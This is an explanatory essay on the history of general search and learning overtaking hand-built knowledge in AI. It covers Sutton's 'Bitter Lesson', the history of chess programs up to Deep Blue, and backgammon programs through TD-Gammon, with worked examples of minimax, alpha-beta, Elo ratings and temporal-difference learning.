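# How general search and learning overtook hand-built knowledge in artificial intelligence

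## The claim, the four cases and the terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs for tasks that take thought when people do them, such as playing chess, understanding speech or translating a letter. Since the 1950s, researchers have used both hand-built knowledge and general methods. Hand-built knowledge consists of facts, rules or measurements about the task that people write into the program, such as the chess maxim that rooks belong on open files. General methods are procedures that work on many tasks and improve as computers get faster. The main ones are search, in which a program examines many possible moves or solutions before choosing one, and learning, in which a program sets its own numerical values from data or experience. In field after field, researchers first relied heavily on hand-built knowledge, but programs that relied on search or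 learning later overtook theirs.

The best-known account of these episodes is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short web essay that Richard Sutton published on 13 March 2019. Sutton (2019) argued that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial, error and reward, and received the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

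### Sutton's argument

The argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A familiar example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the cost of a calculation halves every two years, a fixed budget buys about three times as much computation after three years, 32 times as much after ten, and about a thousand times as much after twenty.

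Sutton says most researchers work as if the amount of available computation were constant. That is roughly true over a single project, and when computation is fixed, knowledge of the task is one of the few things that can improve a program. So researchers build what they know into their programs. Sutton grants that this always helps in the short term and that the work is satisfying.

Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can start to obstruct progress. Sutton argues that this happens because researchers who spend time encoding knowledge have less time to work on using computation better, and because they grow attached to the approach they have invested in. He adds that built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it less able to benefit from a faster computer. For example, a chess program with a rule against considering a certain kind of move will miss good moves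 of that kind, however fast its computer is.

In the last step, somebody makes the breakthrough by applying search or learning on a larger scale than was practical before. The lesson is "bitter" because the winning method defeats one that researchers preferred. Sutton says the chess researchers whose approach lost took it badly.

Sutton's advice goes much further than the history he draws it from. He argues that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so researchers should stop building in even basic notions such as space, objects or symmetry, and build in only the methods by which a program can discover them. One can accept the history and still doubt the advice. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Anna Rogers, 2026) separates a "soft" reading of the essay, on which methods that rely on computation have historically beaten methods that rely on human knowledge,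 from a "hard" reading, on which scale is all anyone needs. Sutton's own wording fits the soft reading better, since he credits progress in speech recognition both to cheap computation and to the discovery of a way to use it. He has also limited the claim, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that the lesson is an empirical observation about one period of 70 years and need not hold for the next 70.

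### The four cases, and three more

Sutton bases the argument on four fields. In chess, most researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, but IBM's Deep Blue relied on massive, deep search when it beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, researchers worked hard to avoid search, but about 20 years after Deep Blue's win, their programs were surpassed by ones that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, beginning in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more computation beat systems containing knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers once had programs look for edges, simple solid shapes or other features the researchers had designed, but networks that learn what to look for now perform much better.

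The same contest took place in backgammon, machine translation and the analysis of language. Sutton described TD-Gammon, a self-taught backgammon program, to Patel as the precursor of AlphaGo, which later beat the best human Go players. Translation programs moved from rules written by linguists to statistics drawn from translated texts, and then to neural networks. The essay says only that statistics and computation gradually came to dominate the analysis of language, but the contrast there is unusually clear. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that formal grammars failed because people had to write every dictionary entry by hand, so coverage grew only as fast as they could write them. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), today's chatbots use none of the grammatical parsers or logical formulas that dominated much of the field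 in the late twentieth century.

General methods won in all seven fields, so we can't learn from these examples how often such methods lose. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer who published notes on the essay, gives a counterexample from outside AI. Progress in splitting large integers into their prime factors has come far more from better algorithms devised by people than from faster computers.

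### Search, evaluation and features

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), the founding paper of computer chess, gives a small example of search. White has three possible moves and Black has three possible replies to each, so there are nine possible positions after two plies (a ply is one move by one player). Each position has a score, and a high score is good for White. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, which is +1 after White's first option, −7 after the second and −6 after the third. White therefore chooses the first move and can count on at least +1.

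A chess player has about 30 legal moves at each turn. One move by each side leads to roughly a thousand positions, and two moves by each side to roughly a million. Each further ply, or move by one side, multiplies the work of a plain search by about 30, so a computer 30 times as fast can look one ply further ahead in the same time. Cheaper computation therefore improves play by allowing a deeper search.

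The scores come from an evaluation function, the part of a game program that scores a position without looking further ahead. Chess programs need one because no computer can follow every line of chess to the end of the game. Shannon proposed one that adds up each side's pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It then subtracts half a point for each doubled, isolated or backward pawn (three kinds of badly placed pawn) and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The score is White's total minus Black's. If White is a knight ahead but has two more doubled pawns and four fewer legal moves than Black, the score is 3 − 1 − 0.4, or 1.6 in White's favour.

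The quantities that go into such a sum are called features. A feature is a measured property of the input that a program uses to make a decision. The number of doubled pawns is a feature of a chess position, the direction of an edge is a feature of a photograph, and the ending "-ed" is a feature of a word.

### Learning and neural networks

Suppose a program has to mark the verbs in a text. A linguist could give it the rule that words ending in "-ed" are verbs. A learning program would count how often the rule holds in a sample where people have already marked the verbs. If 900 of 1,000 words ending in "-ed" are verbs and the rest are words like "hundred" and "bed", the program stores 0.9 and weighs it against other evidence, such as the word before. A larger sample gives better numbers without the linguist having to write more rules.

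A neural network is a learning program made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The output goes to the next layer. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the first layer receives the brightness of every pixel and the last layer produces ten scores, one for each digit.

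Training usually starts from random weights, so the first answers are worthless. Gradient descent then improves them. For every weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For example, suppose the output is w × 2, the correct answer is 3, and the weight w starts at 0.5. The output is 1, and the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so increasing w reduces the error. If the program subtracts 0.05 times the slope from w, w becomes 0.9, the output rises to 1.8, and the squared error falls to 1.44. Large networks repeat this step for millions or billions of weights over very many examples, so learning, like search, can use as much computation as its users can pay for.

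Sutton told Patel that researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods" because these methods relied only on general principles, and reserved "strong" for systems that people had filled with knowledge.

### "Hand-built" is a matter of degree

Shannon chose his features from chess manuals and admitted that the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 were rough guesses. A program could keep his features and fit the weights to thousands of recorded games. A person would then have decided that doubled pawns matter, and the program would have learned how much they matter from the games. Such a program is partly hand-built and partly learned, as are many of the systems in this history.

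Deep Blue is one of them. Nielsen calls it a hybrid because it examined some 200 million positions per second at its peak but scored them with about 8,000 features, many of them taken from expert chess knowledge. AlphaZero, a later program, had no hand-made features. It started with only the rules and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing itself. Nielsen guesses, and says he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost heavily to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997.

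The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the point more strongly in *A Better Lesson*, a week after Sutton's essay appeared. Image-labeling networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small learned filters everywhere in the picture. People designed them that way because they know an object can appear anywhere in the frame. People also choose the rest of the network's structure and the training procedure, and they label the training images. Brooks argues that this only moves the human work elsewhere, and that a label is as much built-in knowledge as a rule.

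Sutton himself says that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, so the disagreement is over how much these matter. Brooks is right that the human contribution has not gone to zero. But the assumption that objects can appear anywhere holds for nearly all images, while a rule about the colour of stop signs helps only with stop signs, and counting everything that people put in would miss that difference. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, are even harder to classify. Sutton told Patel that it is an open question whether they are a case of the bitter lesson, because they use massive computation but also learn from text that contains vast amounts of human knowledge.

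### How to measure an overtaking

Sutton gives no figure for any of his margins. Nielsen objects that Sutton's "ultimately" gives no guidance, since it could mean five years or a hundred. A claim that one method overtook another needs a test of both methods, the margin between them, and a date. The crossover is the date when the best search-based or learned system first beats the best hand-built one on the same test.

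In speech recognition the test is a set of recordings and the usual measure is the word error rate: wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words spoken. Eight such mistakes in a passage of 100 words make a rate of 8%. In games the test is play itself, and the usual measure is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the score between the two players. In the form that Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, set out for American tournaments, a player who is d points ahead has

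expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of one half. For d = 200, the power is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over 100 games, that could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. For d = 400, the power is 10^(−1), or 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The 400 in the formula is a convenience. According to the course notes in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), American chess already treated 200 points as the width of a class of players, and dividing by 400 gives a player one class ahead an expected score close to 75%.

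The predictions are accurate to within a few percentage points. The table used by the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), matches the formula for a lead of 200 points, giving 0.76, but gives 0.92 for a lead of 400. In 836 games between players exactly 400 points apart, the favourites scored 88.2%, according to ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*. A more serious limit is that ratings are meaningful only among players linked by games, directly or through common opponents, so a program's rating from games against other programs does not show how well it would do against people.

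With a crossover established, five questions remain to ask of each field:

- What was the engineered method, and what knowledge did people write into it?
- What replaced it: search, learning or some mixture?
- Why did it lose? Sutton's answer is cheaper computation, but larger collections of data or a better algorithm could also be the cause.
- How long did the change take, from the first serious attempt with the general method to the crossover and then to general adoption?
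- What human knowledge stayed in the winner? If a winning program still held thousands of expert features, its victory is evidence for the power of search and much weaker evidence that the features were a mistake.

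## Full-width search against selective search in chess, 1950 to 1997

In 1950 Shannon described two kinds of chess program. His Type A program uses full-width search, often known as brute force. It examines every legal move for both sides down to a fixed depth and then applies its evaluation function. His Type B program uses selective search, examining only plausible moves and following forcing lines until the position is quiet enough to score.

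Shannon expected Type A to play slowly and badly. Looking three moves ahead for each side produces about a billion positions, so a computer that scored one every microsecond, a speed he considered very optimistic, would need more than 16 minutes per move. The program would also stop at the set depth even in the middle of an exchange. If White had just captured a queen and Black was about to recapture, it would count White as a queen ahead.

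Chess masters search more selectively. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked masters to think aloud while choosing a move, and in the example Shannon printed, the master considered only 44 positions. Shannon therefore proposed a second hand-written function to decide whether a move was worth exploring. It would favour checks, captures and attacks, and become stricter at greater depth. He warned that it must not throw out moves that only look bad, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it. These moves are often very strong because the opponent cannot take the piece safely.

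### Lists of plausible moves

Most early chess programs were Type B. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, early programmers were inspired by de Groot's experiments and did not yet have the shortcut that later made full-width search practical.

Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704, from the late 1950s, picked the seven most plausible moves in each position and looked four plies ahead. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, it scored the final positions on material, mobility, control of territory and the king's defences. Seven moves at each of four plies make 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,800 positions, which took the machine about eight minutes. Searching all 30 or so legal moves at every ply would have required about 838,000 positions, or 40 hours per move at the same speed.

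Later programs shortened the list as they went deeper. The Kotok-McCarthy program, written by Alan Kotok and fellow MIT students under the AI pioneer John McCarthy, considered four moves at the first ply, three at the second, two at the third and fourth, and one at each of the next four, which leaves 48 lines of play. Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack, also from MIT, used lists of 15, 15, 9, 9 and 7 moves, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Type B Strategy*. Its five-ply search could reach 127,575 final positions, compared with about 24 million for a plain full-width search. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) reports that Mac Hack was better than every earlier program and most casual players, though it also had a better evaluation function.

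The former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik was more ambitious and wanted a program to select moves by a master's criteria, so that it would need to examine very few positions. Friedel (2020) recalls visiting Botvinnik's team in Moscow in 1982 with Ken Thompson, who had built the champion chess machine at the time. The team could not show them a computer or a program, but explained how its method would find a famous bishop sacrifice that Botvinnik had played in 1938.

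Thompson then gave them a position from a 1913 game in which a queen sacrifice forces checkmate, but Friedel had quietly removed a white pawn, which made the sacrifice lose. The team worked through the position with pencil and paper and announced that their program would find the sacrifice in under two minutes. This is one visitor's anecdote, told 38 years later. It illustrates the difficulty because general reasons for sacrificing a queen apply about equally with and without the pawn, and only calculation shows that the sacrifice wins in one position and loses in the other.

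Even a good list of moves often fails in a deep search. Suppose the list includes the right move 95% of the time. To find the best line of six plies, the program needs the right move on the list at every ply. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the program fails to find the best line in roughly one search out of four. Over a 40-move game, the chance that the list includes the right move at the first ply of every search is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

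The moves that selective search skips also tend to be the important ones. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2006), Newborn, who organised the first computer chess tournament in 1970, gives the example of a rule in early programs against moving knights to the side of the board. He estimates that the rule works 98% of the time, but that in the other 2% a program could do something exciting by breaking it.

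The first match between two chess programs tested this weakness. Starting in November 1966, the Kotok-McCarthy program played four games by telegraph against a full-width program from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics (ITEP) in Moscow. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Stanford-ITEP Match*, the Soviet program ran on a weaker computer. It drew the first two games searching three plies and won the other two searching five.

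In the fourth game, for example, the Kotok-McCarthy program pushed a pawn two squares on its seventh move, which let Black's knight move with a double check and then capture a rook. The capture came three plies after the pawn move, so any four-ply full-width search would have found it. Botvinnik remarked that the American program's rule for rejecting moves "threw out the baby with the bath water." Four games are a small sample, but faster hardware cannot explain the result, because the program on the better computer lost.

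### How full-width search became affordable

Full-width and selective programs both choose moves by minimax. In Shannon's example of nine positions, White picks the move with the best score after Black's best reply. Alpha-beta pruning gets the same result while examining fewer positions.

In that example, White's first move guarantees a score of +1. Suppose the first reply the program examines to White's second move scores −7. Black can then hold White to −7 or less, so White will not choose that move, and the program skips the other two replies. If the program also examines Black's best reply to the third move first, it examines five positions instead of nine and still chooses correctly. The name comes from two numbers the program keeps during the search. Alpha is the score that one side can already count on, and beta is the limit to which the other side can hold it.

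The saving grows quickly with depth. If there are W legal moves in every position and the program searches D plies, plain minimax examines W^D final positions. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that alpha-beta needs at least

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean that D/2 is rounded up in the first term and down in the second. For three moves and two plies, this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as above. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position by Marsland's figure, so a six-ply search has 35⁶ = 1,838,265,625 final positions without pruning and 35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749 in the best case with it. At one position per microsecond, half an hour becomes less than a tenth of a second.

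The exponent halves because one good reply is enough to refute a bad move. The program has to try all 35 moves for one side, but only one reply to each for the other. Each extra ply therefore multiplies the work by about six on average instead of 35, so a program can search about twice as deep in the same time.

To reach alpha-beta's best case, the program must try the best move first in every position. It cannot know that move in advance, but simple guesses help a lot, such as first trying captures or moves that worked well elsewhere in the search. These guesses still rely on chess knowledge, but a wrong one only wastes time, whereas a selective program that wrongly rejects a move never searches it.

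Three more techniques were in general use by 1980:

- Iterative deepening means searching one ply deep, then two, then three, and so on until time runs out. The repetition costs little because the last search is by far the largest, and each search shows the next one which moves to try first. Newborn told the Computer History Museum that this took programs from weak Class A, two grades below master, to almost master level within a year or two.
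- A transposition table stores the results for positions already searched, so the program does not repeat the work when a different order of moves leads to the same position. In endgames it commonly cuts the search time by a factor of five.
- Quiescence search continues past the set depth with captures and a few other forceful moves until the position is quiet. This solves the problem of stopping in the middle of an exchange of queens.

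Quiescence search is selective and was one of the two improvements that defined Shannon's Type B. "Full-width" programs were therefore partly Type B, though they rejected the other improvement, the list of plausible moves near the start of the search.

Searching to a fixed depth still causes mistakes through what programmers call the horizon effect. In an example that Marsland takes from the computer scientist Hermann Kaindl, a bishop is about to win Black's queen. Black can block the bishop's path with four pawns, one after another, and the bishop takes each of them. Each block and capture takes two plies, so an eight-ply search ends with four pawns lost and the queen apparently safe.

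### The crossover

Chess, the strongest chess program of the early 1970s, was selective, searching only a fixed number of the best-looking moves in each position. Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen, two students at Northwestern University, began it in 1968. David Slate, who had already started a chess program of his own, joined them in 1969. Chess won the first three American computer chess championships, from 1970 to 1972. Slate and Atkin later judged that it had played like a low Class C player, a modest club standard, and that this had been enough to beat the other programs.

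In 1973 they rewrote the program. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes their explanation that they had grown deeply dissatisfied with their move selector and "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching". They also wanted a simpler program, because the old code was so messy that the evaluation function was hard to find in the printout. The new version, Chess 4.0, won the 1973 championship within months, with little testing.

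At the first world computer championship, in Stockholm in 1974, Chess 4.0 lost to a selective program called Chaos. But Kaissa, a full-width program descended from the ITEP one, won all its games, including the one against Chaos, and took the title. Chess 4.6 won the second championship in 1977. The crossover is best dated to 1973 or 1974, about seven years after the telegraph match, though Chess 4.0's loss to Chaos shows that the margin was still small.

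Ken Thompson and Joe Condon designed and built Belle at Bell Laboratories in 1977, according to the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005). Belle used special circuits to generate moves and search quickly. In 1980 it tied with Chaos for first place at the third world championship and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. It was a single playoff, and Belle's hardware was unusual, but other programmers were also adopting full-width search. Cray Blitz began as a selective program, but its programmers switched to full-width search when they got a faster computer. They kept much of their chess knowledge in the program, and it won the 1983 championship.

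Selective search still had some successes. David Wilkins's program Paradise used chess knowledge to form a few plans in each position and checked them with a very small search. On a standard set of tactical problems, it found the right move more often than Chess 4.4 but took nine times as long. It never became a competitive player. Even Condon and Thompson thought that selective search might become a faster route to strong play, but only after an intellectual breakthrough.

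### How much was a ply worth?

In the late 1970s Thompson measured the value of search depth by playing two copies of Belle against each other. Both had the same knowledge, but one searched a ply deeper. In matches of 20 games, the three-ply copy scored 4 points against the four-ply copy, and the four-ply copy scored 5½ against the five-ply copy. By the Elo formula, these scores correspond to rating leads of about 240 and 170 points for the deeper copy, though 20 games are too few to show that the second lead was really smaller.

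Thompson then played every search depth from four to nine plies against every other. At shallow depths, an extra ply added about 250 rating points, or roughly 100 for each doubling of speed, but the gains shrank above a rating of about 2000. In 2005 he recalled that a rough extrapolation from the early 1980s had suggested a program would need to search 12 or 13 plies to contend for the world title. That estimate turned out to be very close, though he was describing it after the fact.

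Other teams kept making their machines faster. Hitech, which Hans Berliner and Carl Ebeling built at Carnegie Mellon University with custom chips for generating moves, tied for first place in the 1986 world computer championship. Deep Thought, built by students at the same university, had its move generator on a single chip and searched about 700,000 positions per second. In 1988 it became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, and in 1989 it won the world computer championship. Newborn thought that Deep Thought's designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, did better than Berliner partly because Hsu's approach was simpler and easier to get working.

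The date when a machine would beat the world champion was still hard to predict. At a 1984 panel, Newborn had predicted that a computer would become the unassailed expert on chess in five years, two other programmers had said around the end of the century, and Marsland had said never, or not until the limits of human skill are known.

### What was inside Deep Blue

Part of the Deep Thought team moved to IBM and built Deep Blue, which lost to Garry Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the 1997 machine had 480 chess chips and averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the match. The often quoted figure of 200 million was typical of quiet positions. In three minutes the machine searched every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies.

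The design combined full-width search with a highly selective search. Deep Thought had lost a correspondence match to the chess master Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked much further ahead than the machine in the lines that mattered. The team concluded that no computer could match strong players by searching every line to the same depth, so they added the selective search on top of the full-width search, which they kept to guard against simple errors.

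The selective part of the search used credits. If one move was much better than all the alternatives, the program treated it as forced and gave the side making it credit worth a fraction of a ply. When a line had collected enough credit, the program searched it deeper. In two test positions from the 1997 match, a smaller version of the machine with a nominal depth of 12 plies followed some lines to an estimated 40 plies. The team gave up about two plies of full-width depth to make this possible. Deep Blue used selection to add depth to some lines. Unlike a Type B program, it did not drop moves because they looked implausible.

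Deep Blue's evaluation function contained about 8,000 features, up from 6,400 in 1996, and people had designed and weighted most of them by hand. One group of features scored rooks by the file, or column, they stood on. A rook behind its own pawn usually scored lower, but if the pawn might soon leave the file by capturing an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the value of an open file. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Grandmasters also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and the machine used statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games.

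Between the matches, the team judged the search good enough and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function. They barely changed the code that divided the search among the processors, although they later estimated that it used the full machine at only about 8 to 12% efficiency. They also more than doubled the number of chips and made each one faster. The better result in 1997 could therefore have come from speed, knowledge or luck over six games.

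In practice matches before the 1996 match, a version of Deep Blue with 24 chips scored 2½ points out of 6 against three grandmasters. Before the 1997 match, a 24-chip version with the new evaluation function scored 3 out of 4 against two others. The later chips were only about a quarter faster, so the new knowledge probably helped. But the opponents were different, and ten games are weak evidence. A proper test would have combined Deep Blue's search with a simple evaluation function like Shannon's, and the team reports no such match.

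### What brute force won

Full-width search prevailed over selective search because hand-written rules for rejecting moves were too unreliable. By the late 1980s, no leading program depended on such rules near the start of its search. Sutton is right that massive search beat this kind of human knowledge, but his account leaves out how much other knowledge the winning programs used.

Calling this approach "brute force" also overstates the role of hardware. With 35 moves per position, a plain minimax search to 12 plies has about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ final positions. At 126 million per second, Deep Blue would have needed about 850 years for each move. Alpha-beta, a mathematical idea that contains no knowledge of chess, made searches this deep practical. Faster computers mattered so much because alpha-beta had reduced the computation needed for each extra ply.

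Programs also continued to use selective search. By 1997 many used null-move pruning, in which the program supposes that a player passes and then runs a shallower search. If the position is still too good for the opponent to allow, the program skips the full search. This decision depends on the result of the shallower search, not on how a move looks. Deep Blue did not use the method, and Campbell and colleagues later said that such pruning might have improved the machine significantly.

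Search had not replaced evaluation either. In the 1984 North American championship, the program Nuchess captured a pawn, starting a forced exchange that left its opponent with an unstoppable pawn still on its starting square. A person would have seen the danger at a glance, but the pawn was several moves from becoming a queen, beyond the reach of the program's search. Just before Kasparov's second match, Marsland and Björnsson (1997) wrote in *From MiniMax to Manhattan* that chess programs still had no concept of long-term planning and partly compensated with deep search. They expected further major improvements to come from more knowledge. Since entering it by hand was slow and tedious, they wanted tools that could extract it automatically from large databases.

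## A backgammon program that learned to judge positions by playing itself

In 1997 chess programmers still wrote most of their evaluation functions by hand, although a checkers program had learned some of its own weights as early as the 1950s. Arthur Samuel of IBM published the method in 1959. Like Shannon's proposed chess program, Samuel's program scored a position by adding up weighted features. Samuel chose the features, some with help from checkers experts, and the program adjusted the weights by playing against itself.

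A score that takes the next few moves into account is usually more accurate than one that does not, so Samuel's program compared its direct score for a position with the score from a search and shifted the weights to bring the two closer. But if every weight were zero, every position would score zero and the two scores would agree perfectly, even though they would not distinguish good checkers positions from bad ones. The IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro (1992) notes in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* that Samuel had to give the program a fixed intermediate goal, getting ahead in pieces, in addition to winning.

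### BKG and its hand-written evaluation

In backgammon, two players roll two dice to race 15 pieces each along a track of 24 spaces, called points. A player who lands on a single enemy piece sends it back to the start, and two or more pieces on a point block the opponent. A player who takes all their pieces off the board before the opponent has taken any off wins a "gammon", worth double. Players can also double the stakes during the game.

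Deep search is impractical in backgammon because there are 21 different rolls and about 20 ways to play each. Every ply multiplies the number of positions by about 400, compared with 35 in chess, so three plies lead to 64 million positions in backgammon and about 43,000 in chess.

Hans Berliner, who later built the chess machine Hitech, started work on a backgammon program in 1974 because in chess he could not separate the effects of evaluation from those of search. His program, BKG, simply scored the position after each legal play and chose the play that scored best.

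Berliner's *Computer Backgammon* (1980) describes three attempts at the evaluation function. The first gave each feature a fixed weight, which could reflect only the feature's average importance. The second sorted positions into classes and scored each class differently, but the scores did not match at the boundaries between classes, so the program could not reliably compare a move that kept the two sides in contact with one that turned the game into a race.

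In the third version, the weights changed gradually with the situation. A chess program using this method would reduce the value of a sheltered king a little with every exchange of pieces, instead of switching abruptly to endgame rules. *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) reports that the best version without this method took about 30 months of one person's work, and later versions took another 13. The new method raised the program's score on textbook problems from 45% to 66%, and its score against the best commercial machine from 56% to 78%. Berliner had added little new backgammon knowledge, so most of the gain probably came from combining the existing knowledge better.

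On 15 July 1979, BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in Monte Carlo. It was the first computer program to beat a world champion at a board or card game. But the match lasted only five games, and Berliner acknowledged the program had the better dice. According to Wikipedia's *Luigi Villa*, Villa played better. Bill Robertie, a two-time world champion, later estimated that BKG would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against world-class players.

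### Learning from an expert's moves

Tesauro's first strong program, Neurogammon, used neural networks trained on about 400 games that he had played against himself. For each position, training adjusted the weights so that the move he had chosen scored higher than the other legal moves. The networks received the position of every piece and a set of hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade. Neurogammon convincingly won the backgammon tournament at the 1989 Computer Olympiad and played at the level of a strong intermediate player.

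This program was already partly learned, but someone had to supply the correct moves, and experts are sometimes wrong. Tesauro (1995) points out in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that over 20 years backgammon players had abandoned many beliefs they once held almost unanimously.

### How TD-Gammon learned

Tesauro's next program, TD-Gammon, learned from the results of games against itself. "TD" stands for temporal difference, the change in a program's prediction from one moment to the next. The program used a learning rule that Sutton had published in 1988.

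The first version received only the raw board. Four input numbers described each player's pieces on each point. Three covered the cases of one, two and three pieces, and the fourth represented any beyond three. For 24 points and two players, that makes 192 numbers. Six more described the pieces off the board, the pieces waiting to re-enter, and whose turn it was, for a total of 198. Tesauro called this approach "knowledge-free", but separate inputs for one piece and two pieces make it easier to learn that a single piece is vulnerable.

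The inputs fed a layer of up to 40 hidden units, which fed the output. In the simplest version, the output Y estimated the probability that White would win. To choose a move, the program searched one ply ahead. It generated every legal play for the roll, ran the network on each resulting position, and picked the play with the highest Y for White or the lowest for Black. The full version estimated the chances of ordinary wins and gammons separately and chose the play with the best expected payoff.

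After each move, the program changed every weight w by the rule

w(t+1) − w(t) = α (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k)

where the sum runs over all positions k from 1 to t. The first bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the previous one. The gradient ∇Y(k) is the amount by which Y at position k would change per unit of increase in the weight. The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and λ determines how strongly the new information corrects earlier estimates. Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7.

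For example, suppose the network gives White a 52% chance in the second position of a game and 60% in the third, a difference of 0.08. Suppose also that the gradient for one weight was 0.20 at the first position and 0.10 at the second. The sum is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.24, and the change in the weight is 0.1 × 0.08 × 0.24 = 0.00192. This slightly raises the network's estimates for both earlier positions. With λ = 0, only the second position would count, and the change would be 0.0008. The program makes the same calculation for thousands of weights after every move.

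At the end of the game, the result replaces the next estimate. If White wins after a final estimate of 0.90, the difference is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. If Black wins, it is 0 − 0.90 = −0.90. At first the result mainly corrects the estimates for the last few positions, and over many games the corrections spread to earlier ones. Real results also close the loophole in Samuel's method, because a network that gave every position the same score would keep predicting them wrongly.

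No one had proved that this would work. A network learning from its own games could settle on a bad strategy that succeeds only against itself. The network also played terribly at first. Its weights were random, and its games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between competent players.

### What the raw board was enough for

Tesauro had expected this experiment to be only a baseline for more sensible ones. But within a few thousand games the network had learned to hit its opponent's pieces, avoid leaving its own exposed, and build blocking points. It learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands of games. The best network given only the raw board position had 40 hidden units and trained on 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation.

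Tesauro measured the program's strength by playing it against Gammontool, a typical commercial program. An untrained network won about 1% of games against Gammontool, and the best self-taught one won 66.2%. A network with the same inputs, trained on more than 15,000 positions with an expert's preferred moves, won 59.4%. In 10,000 games between the two trained networks, the self-taught one won 55%. It also won 50% of its games against Neurogammon, even though Neurogammon had hand-designed features.

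The expert-trained network had matched the expert more often than the self-taught network on a set of test positions, so closer imitation did not guarantee better play. Tesauro suggests that imitation led the expert-trained network into complicated blocking positions that it could not handle. The self-taught network trained on the positions that its own style of play produced.

It had also developed features of its own. One hidden unit roughly measured who was ahead in the race, and another measured the prospects of an attack. Samuel had been disappointed that he could not get a program to define its own features.

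### What hand-designed features added

Tesauro then gave a self-taught network all of Neurogammon's features along with the raw board. He reports in the conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* that this network scored 73% against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon. The second result corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points over Neurogammon, and therefore over the raw-board network that had tied with it.

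The features produced only part of this 70-point gain, and how much is unknown. The new network also had 80 hidden units instead of 40 and trained on more than 300,000 games, and both changes usually helped. Isolating the effect of the features would require a raw-board network of the same size with the same training, and Tesauro gives no result for one.

The features stayed in all later versions, which trained for longer and searched deeper:

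| Version | Hidden units | Training games | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board, 1991 | 40 | 200,000 | 1 ply | Even with Neurogammon |
| 1.0, 1991 | 80 | 300,000 | 1 ply | Lost 13 points in 51 games against experts |
| 2.0, 1992 | 80 | 800,000 | 2 plies | Lost 7 points in 38 games against experts |
| 2.1, 1993 | 80 | 1,500,000 | 2 plies | Lost 1 point in 40 games against Robertie |
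| 3.1, 1998 | 160 | More than 6,000,000 | 3 plies | Lost 8 points in 100 games against Malcolm Davis |

In a two-ply search, the program first discards unlikely plays. For each remaining play, it considers all 21 rolls the opponent could make, finds the opponent's best move for each, and averages the estimates of the resulting positions. Averaging reduces the effect of an error in any single estimate.

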